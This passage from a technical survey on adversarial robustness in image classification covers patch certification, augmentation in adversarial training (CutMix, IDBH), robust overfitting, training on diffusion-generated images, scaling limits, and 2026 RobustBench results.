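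Recent work extends certification to other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers images with several correct labels and guarantees that the system will still find a minimum number of them under attack. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label remains among a network's k highest-scoring classes. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the correct label ranks first, but it can be enough when a person or another system makes the final decision.

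## Ordinary augmentation inside adversarial training

Covering parts of the training images makes classifiers easier to certify against patches, but those certificates don't cover small changes spread over the whole picture. The main empirical defence against such changes is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbations computed against its current parameters. A developer can add augmentation by cropping, flipping or partly covering each picture before computing the perturbation. At first, most researchers found little benefit from anything beyond random crops and flips. Later experiments raised robust accuracy by about two to three percentage points, but extra training images raised it much more.

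### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images seldom gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing the same in adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each update). It had fallen to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust accuracy on the training images was still rising. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, robust test accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Rice and colleagues call this decline robust overfitting.

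Their remedy was early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them throughout training and kept the version of the network that scored highest. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, close to the 53.3% of the best version from the whole run. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed substantially better.

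Augmentation did no better than early stopping. Networks trained to the end reached 51.2% robust accuracy with Cutout and 50.9% with Mixup, which blends two photographs. The best versions from these runs scored 53.3% and 53.7%, respectively. Weak settings did not remove the overfitting, and strong ones made the network less accurate throughout training. The only addition that clearly helped was 500,000 extra pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

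### Weight averaging and CutMix

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got more out of augmentation by combining it with weight averaging. The program keeps a second set of parameters, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

Here θ is the parameters being trained, and τ is 0.999. The averaged parameters don't affect training, but the finished classifier uses them. About 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 steps, which is roughly ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size in these experiments.

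Averaging a network's parameters over training steps helps because versions from different steps misclassify different images. Adversarially trained networks behave almost linearly over small changes, so averaging their parameters has much the same effect as averaging their predictions. But the versions all need to be good, and when crops are the only augmentation, robust accuracy declines after the learning rate drops, so the average includes more and more weaker networks.

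CutMix prevents this decline. It pastes a square from one training picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. If a piece of a cat picture covers 30% of a dog picture, the label becomes 70% dog and 30% cat. Without averaging, robust accuracy with CutMix peaked at about the same level as with crops, but then stayed level for the rest of training. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions of the model from one such run. Their robust accuracies were nearly equal, but on 10,000 test images, each version made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

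The best averaging length also fits this explanation. With crops, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, which averages over roughly 130 steps, whereas with CutMix a longer average was always better.

Rebuffi and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and one additional attack, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With model weight averaging, a Wide ResNet scored 49.7% without augmentation, 54.4% with random crops and 57.5% with CutMix. The 4.7-point gain from random crops was larger than the further 3.1-point gain from CutMix. In a network seven times larger, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1% and clean accuracy from 86.0% to 87.3%. In a ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

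These gains don't seem to come from gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no errors that the gradient attacks had missed, and robust accuracy stopped falling after about 50 attack steps. Unlike a filter or a random transformation, augmentation also adds no preprocessing step to the finished classifier for an attacker to bypass.

Rebuffi and colleagues augmented each image before computing the perturbation. The reverse order worked significantly worse, because pasting over a perturbed image destroys part of the perturbation, so the network trains on a weaker attack.

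### Which operations help

CutMix and Cutout worked best with large windows, about 20 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image. Mixup gained only about one point, and worked best when one of the two pictures was hardly visible. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained networks with one operation at a time. Inverting the colours reduced robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points relative to the median operation, and posterising and solarising each clearly reduced it at one of the two strengths tested. The other differences were mostly below one point, too small to rank the operations on a validation set of 1,024 images.

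The researchers suspect that augmentation for adversarial training has to preserve fine detail. Pasting a square into an image preserves this detail except at the square's edges, while blending and posterising alter it across the whole picture. AugMix blends, posterises and solarises, so it may be a poor choice for adversarial training even though it works well on common corruptions. The researchers did not test it.

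RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations. Removing the three harmful operations raised its robust accuracy from 55.5% to 56.5%. Adding this reduced version to CutMix gave 58.1%, slightly better than CutMix alone.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) places more importance on the variety of augmentations. It used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Of the operations tested alone, only changing the contrast improved robustness, and solarising clearly reduced it. But solarising still contributed to the gain from a random mixture of many operations.

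### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, tried to explain why some augmentations work and others don't. They define the hardness of an augmentation as

robust accuracy on the original test images / robust accuracy on the augmented test images,

measured on a network that had adversarial training but no augmentation. Their network scored 46.9% on the originals. Rotating the test images by 12° reduced this to about 35%, a hardness of 1.3. Rotating them by 31° reduced it to about 15%, a hardness of 3.1.

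Harder augmentation reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point, it also raised robust accuracy, though it usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Beyond that point, both fell because the network could no longer fit the altered images. More diverse augmentation generally improved both kinds of accuracy. Li and Spratling increased diversity by, for example, using more kinds of operation or applying Cutout at a new position each time.

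The best augmentation hardness depends on the size of the network. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for a narrow network and 20 for a ResNet-18. AutoAugment raised the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered the narrow network's by 2.5. A follow-up method, *AROID* (2023), learns during training which augmentation to apply to each image.

Li and Spratling's own recipe, IDBH, applies up to four operations in sequence.

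- It flips the image.
- It removes a random number of rows and columns from the edges and puts the rest at a random position on a black background.
- It changes the colours or the shape.
- It erases a random rectangle.

A search over augmentation strengths and probabilities kept the hardness in a useful range. The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255. "Best" is the version early stopping would keep, and "end" is the final network.

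| Augmentation | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, end | Robust, best, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 82.5 | 48.2 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Cutout | 83.4 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| CutMix | 82.5 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| AutoAugment | 83.4 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 49.5 |
| IDBH, strong version | 84.0 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 51.5 |

IDBH without early stopping was 1.8 points more robust than crops and flips with early stopping. The best version trained with IDBH also had higher clean accuracy than the best version trained with crops and flips. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) tested IDBH separately and also found it effective.

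In Li and Spratling's experiments, CutMix gained 1.5 points without weight averaging and 1.4 points with it, so it doesn't always need averaging, although Rebuffi and colleagues' results had suggested that it does. The comparison is not exact, because Li and Spratling used a smaller network and trained longer with CutMix than with the other augmentations. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the benefit of CutMix seemed to depend on a smooth activation function and on exempting the normalisation layers from weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

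An earlier study reported a large gain in robustness from AutoAugment, measured with PGD. Li and Spratling reproduced the gain under PGD but found that it almost disappeared under AutoAttack. Changing the training images can therefore make a weak attack such as PGD less effective without making the network much more robust.

### The same operations without adversarial training

Augmentation can't replace adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Kamath and colleagues described earlier, training on rotated images alone gave no protection from PGD, and adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points.

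The hardness of the augmentation may explain this loss. Kamath and colleagues rotated images by up to 180°, and in Li and Spratling's test, a rotation of 31° was enough to cut robust accuracy by two thirds. Milder augmentation can help, as the results for crops and CutMix show.

Li and Spratling also note that earlier studies of ordinary training recommended increasing both hardness and diversity. Adversarial training is a harder task, so it leaves the network less capacity to fit difficult augmented images. An augmentation that gives the best clean accuracy in ordinary training may therefore be too hard for adversarial training.

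### Generated training images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, argue that ordinary augmentation can't achieve much because an altered copy stays close to its original. They instead trained a diffusion model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used it to generate new ones. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then trained the robust network on a mixture of original and generated images. Robust accuracy reached 66.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier result without extra data.

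Even unrealistic generated images can be of some use. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class and sampled images from it. The samples were little more than coloured blurs, but replacing a fifth of each training batch with them raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

More realistic pictures helped much more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.7% robust accuracy with a newer diffusion model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% with 300 million generated pictures, or 6,000 for every original. The table compares these results with those for CutMix, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

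| Source | Augmentation or generator | Added images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Crops | None | 57.2 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | CutMix | None | 60.1 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Crops | 500,000 real | 65.9 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | CutMix | 500,000 real | 66.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Early diffusion model | Generated | 66.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Newer diffusion model | 50 million generated | 70.7 |
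| Bartoldson and colleagues | Several newer models | 300 million generated | 74 |

The first four rows use the same network design. CutMix added 2.9 points on the original training set, while 500,000 extra photographs added 8.7. With those photographs in the training set, CutMix added only 0.7 points, and in a smaller network it lowered robust accuracy by one point. Network size and training also differ in the last three rows, so their gains don't come from the pictures alone.

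Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same vision transformer for the same number of epochs and varied only the share of generated images. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with original images only, 73.8% with 90% generated images and 73.6% with generated images only. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4% in both conditions that used generated images. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so these gains of about 17 points are probably larger than they would be for most networks.

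Wu and colleagues trained without early stopping and kept the final network. Few of their 50 million generated pictures are repeated often enough for the network to memorise them, which largely removes the overfitting that augmentation was meant to prevent.

### The limits of scaling

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on generated sets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted a formula to the results. For perfect generated pictures, the predicted loss is

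L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit in a small test with people, who gave the original label to about 90% of the images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. Most of the rest had changed so much that the label no longer fitted. A perfect score against AutoAttack would therefore require a classifier to disagree with people about some images.

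The formula also predicts that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors. The 74% network needed just over 10²¹. Extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but the result supports the paper's argument that further progress needs better methods as well as larger computers. Choosing network and dataset sizes more carefully made it possible to match the previous best result with 20% less computation.

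*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) extends the use of diffusion models beyond generating images by training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. This improved adversarial training consistently across datasets.

### Best results in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained entries from the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust entry in each category.

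| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Best ordinary classifier, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

Adversarial training explains only part of the difference in clean accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers also have different designs from the adversarially trained ones. Bunzel compared each ImageNet entry with an ordinary network of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 points in clean accuracy. The average loss for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons used similar rather than identical designs.

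Progress on the leaderboard has slowed; its newest entry dates from 2024. The largest transformer trained by Wu and colleagues reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the record, and its clean accuracy of 95.8% was higher than the record holder's. It trained for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, which would take about 43 hours at the reported speed, counting 50,000 images as one epoch.

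Robust accuracy still depends on the attack used to measure it. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reported new tests of RobustBench networks on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. One ConvNeXt network, with 73.4% clean accuracy, scored 55.1% under 100 steps of PGD and 50.1% under AutoAttack. This five-point difference is larger than the gain from CutMix in any of Rebuffi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.
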